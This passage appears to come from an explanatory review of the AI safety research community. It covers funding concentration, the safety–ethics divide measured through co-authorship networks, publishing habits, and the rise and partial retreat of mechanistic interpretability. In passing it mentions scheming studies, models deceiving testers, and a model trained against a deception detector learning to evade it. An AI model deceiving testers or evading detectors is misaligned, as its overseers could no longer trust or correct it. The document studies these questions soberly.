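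Money also drew in some computer science professors, who used FTX grants to take a term off teaching and, in Ahmed's view, did not ask what the donor wanted to promote. This account of how ideas and recruits move through the field is plausible, but it does not measure how much each activity mattered. Starting from one donor's grants also makes the effective altruists easier to see than, say, an academic who had worked on reliable software for years without reading LessWrong. Ahmed and her colleagues did not study another community in the same depth, so their results do not show whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields.

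The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. The editors had gathered work that was struggling to find a publisher because, they believed, mainstream computer science discouraged criticism of itself. Critics of AI safety complain of the same arrangement there, in which like-minded people review each other because they feel that ordinary reviewers misunderstand them.

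*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* accepts much of Ahmed's description and proposes a code of conduct in response. The code would require researchers to share their materials publicly and document how they tested their claims, so that outsiders could challenge those claims without first earning anyone's trust.

### The split between AI safety and AI ethics

Research on *AI ethics* has its own conferences and deals mainly with harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased hiring or wrongful arrests after a faulty face match. Some researchers in the field think that talk of human extinction takes money and attention away from people AI is hurting now. Some engineers, however, find calls for justice too vague to build into a system.

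Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart the two groups are. They collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. They kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and a language model then removed papers that were not really about either subject. For each of the 6,442 that remained, they calculated

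*score = safety keywords found ÷ all safety and ethics keywords found*

A paper that scores 1 is pure safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Authors were scored the same way, by adding up their papers. The two fields were almost equal in size, with 2,874 pure safety papers and 2,959 pure ethics papers. Only 609 papers were mixed.

They then built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations were between people of the same type. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors.

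These percentages fit together only if they leave out every collaboration that involved a mixed author. Suppose there are 100 links between two safety authors. The figures then imply about 77 links between two ethics authors and 36 between one of each:

- safety: 100 ÷ (100 + 36) = 73.5%
- ethics: 77 ÷ (77 + 36) = about 68%
- both: (100 + 77) ÷ (100 + 77 + 36) = 83.1%

The 83.1% figure shows a real separation among pure authors, since random pairing would have given about 51%. But it leaves out the mixed authors, who made up 51% of the network and are the most likely to connect the two fields.

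Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and counted how many of these chains ran through the best-connected people. For comparison, they repeated the count after shuffling the authors' labels at random, and again after rewiring the links between authors.

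| Share of chains that run through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing the 100 best-connected | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

The difference between the first two columns is small. Even with meaningless labels, most of the chains pass through a few prolific authors, as they would in many scientific networks. Roytburg and Miller call the connection extremely fragile because the share for the top 1% fell to zero after they removed 100 authors. It also fell to zero in both randomised networks, as expected given that the top 1% is only about 46 people.

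Their test of distance is more convincing. Of the pairs with one author from each field, 16.9% were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were assigned at random. The two groups are therefore somewhat further apart than expected by chance, but far from isolated from each other.

Co-authorship is also a narrow measure of contact, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. Researchers can read, cite and argue with each other without writing a paper together. The data leave out preprints, company reports and forum posts, where alignment researchers publish much of their work. Many of the "safety" authors probably study robustness or security and have no connection with the community that Ahmed described.

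Whether the separation matters depends partly on what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field includes any research aimed at preventing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. By that definition the two camps are specialties within one field, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want them to work more closely together. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) repeats a list of four ways the camps deal with each other: open confrontation, ignoring one another, polite coexistence, and attempts to cooperate while still criticizing each other.

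Roytburg and Miller suggest joint conference tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together. Requiring joint papers would matter more than putting the two groups in the same room, because in the Harvard experiment, sharing a room produced extra partnerships only between people who already worked on the same kind of disease.

### How closed is alignment research?

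Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, makes the fullest case that the field is insular, starting with its funding. Much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, above all Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, also depend on a small circle of such donors. If one large funder likes an approach, a student can find a course, a mentor and a salary in it without having to persuade a sceptic.

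Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer. It pays for at least some criticism of the field it supports, but this still gives one organisation a lot of influence over which criticism people hear.

Geography adds to the effect because researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many have friends, partners and former colleagues at the companies whose models they study. Defenders of this closeness say it saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone he knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. Hiring this way surely takes less effort, and a small team may have no alternative, but every team that does it makes it harder for capable strangers to become known.

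The same preference for speed keeps many researchers away from journals and conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even a fast conference takes about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

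Conference reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and so many let ChatGPT do their reviewing that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, issued a statement condemning it. Machine learning researchers of all kinds now post papers online before review. A good comment thread on a forum may well find more mistakes than two conference reviewers. But commenters choose themselves, and people who reject a post's assumptions are less likely to read it, whereas an editor can send a paper to someone inclined to disagree with it.

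The most specific warning about insularity draws on research from the 1970s, when several teams taught apes to use signs and some teams saw more language in the results than was there. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute argued with colleagues that studies of *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, risk the same mistake. They wrote that a small, close-knit set of overlapping authors had produced most of the alarming papers, and that these authors might read too much into ambiguous behaviour because they already expected powerful AI soon. The argument resembles the finding that claims about drugs and genes hold up less well when the same authors keep confirming them. It is a reason to repeat the experiments with different people and methods, but Summerfield does not take it as proof that scheming is imaginary.

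He presented the comparison at the London Alignment Workshop, to many of the people it concerned. Hobbhahn, whose organisation studies scheming, spoke at the same meeting. Another speaker, Zhijing Jin, listed the field's blind spots, including democratic values and social harms. A very closed field would not have given these critics a platform, although the organisers still chose which ones to invite.

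The field is also attracting more outsiders. Applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years. AAAI, one of the main academic AI conferences, has held special tracks on AI alignment (AAAI, 2025; AAAI, 2026). Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, called safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. This growth should make the field less insular, though the effect would be smaller if most newcomers learn the subject from the same few programmes.

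Researchers also disagree more than outsiders might think. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts what they expected to happen, which research would help most and what mistakes the community had made, and urged them not to defer to other people's opinions. Their answers varied a good deal. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and urging them to think for themselves may have drawn out more disagreement than their choice of projects would suggest.

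### Mechanistic interpretability: a herd or a correction?

If the field does settle on approaches too early, *mechanistic interpretability* is the most likely example. Its researchers try to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute. The approach is attractive because a model might behave well in every test and still be deceiving its testers. Someone who could read the model's internal reasoning would not have to rely on its behaviour.

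The field's meetings helped spread the idea. Chris Olah of Anthropic, one of its pioneers, gave a talk to the 80 machine learning researchers invited to the *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* in February 2023. Since the talk was one of several and the research was already growing, it probably recruited only some of the researchers who later joined. The training programmes and grants must have reached many more. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund, and they also mentioned the free pizza.

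Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Researchers in natural language processing, who had studied the inner workings of language models for years, complained that the newcomers ignored academic venues and kept rediscovering existing methods. Nobody has measured how much work the newcomers duplicated because of this insularity, but a reviewer from the older field could have quickly spotted some of it.

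Google DeepMind, which had one of the leading teams, then changed direction. In March 2025 the team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's activity into understandable pieces, were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler method. Late that year the company effectively pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. By March 2026 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was presenting "pragmatic interpretability" in London. This approach involves studying how a model behaves in particular tests, without trying to understand its reasoning completely.

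Others were growing more cautious too. Stefan Heimersheim, also of Google DeepMind, told the London meeting that training a model against a deception detector may teach the model to evade the detector. Two months later, the Singapore meeting's note for policymakers left interpretability off its list of the most urgent research.

People seem to have followed one another into the subject to some extent. Grants, mentors and a famous laboratory all encouraged the same work, and students had good career reasons to pursue it whether or not the method worked. Google DeepMind's departure looks more scientific, because its researchers compared a fashionable tool with a plain one on a practical task, published an embarrassing result and moved on. Outsiders had complained earlier, but the decisive evidence seems to have come from people who had worked on the approach for years and knew how to test it.

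The field never settled on interpretability alone. Of the 34 talks in the summary of the London workshop, only about three focused on interpretability, and the rest ranged from biological weapons to European law. The organisers may have wanted variety, so this is weak evidence of what most researchers work on. Still, premature convergence describes new students better than it describes the whole field.

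The change of direction could itself become a fashion, with students and funders following Google DeepMind towards pragmatic methods as readily as they followed Anthropic before. One team's disappointing results with one tool do not prove that nobody can ever understand a model completely. It would help if a few stubborn groups kept trying to do so, as it would in Zollman's model, where researchers all abandon a good treatment after an unlucky start.
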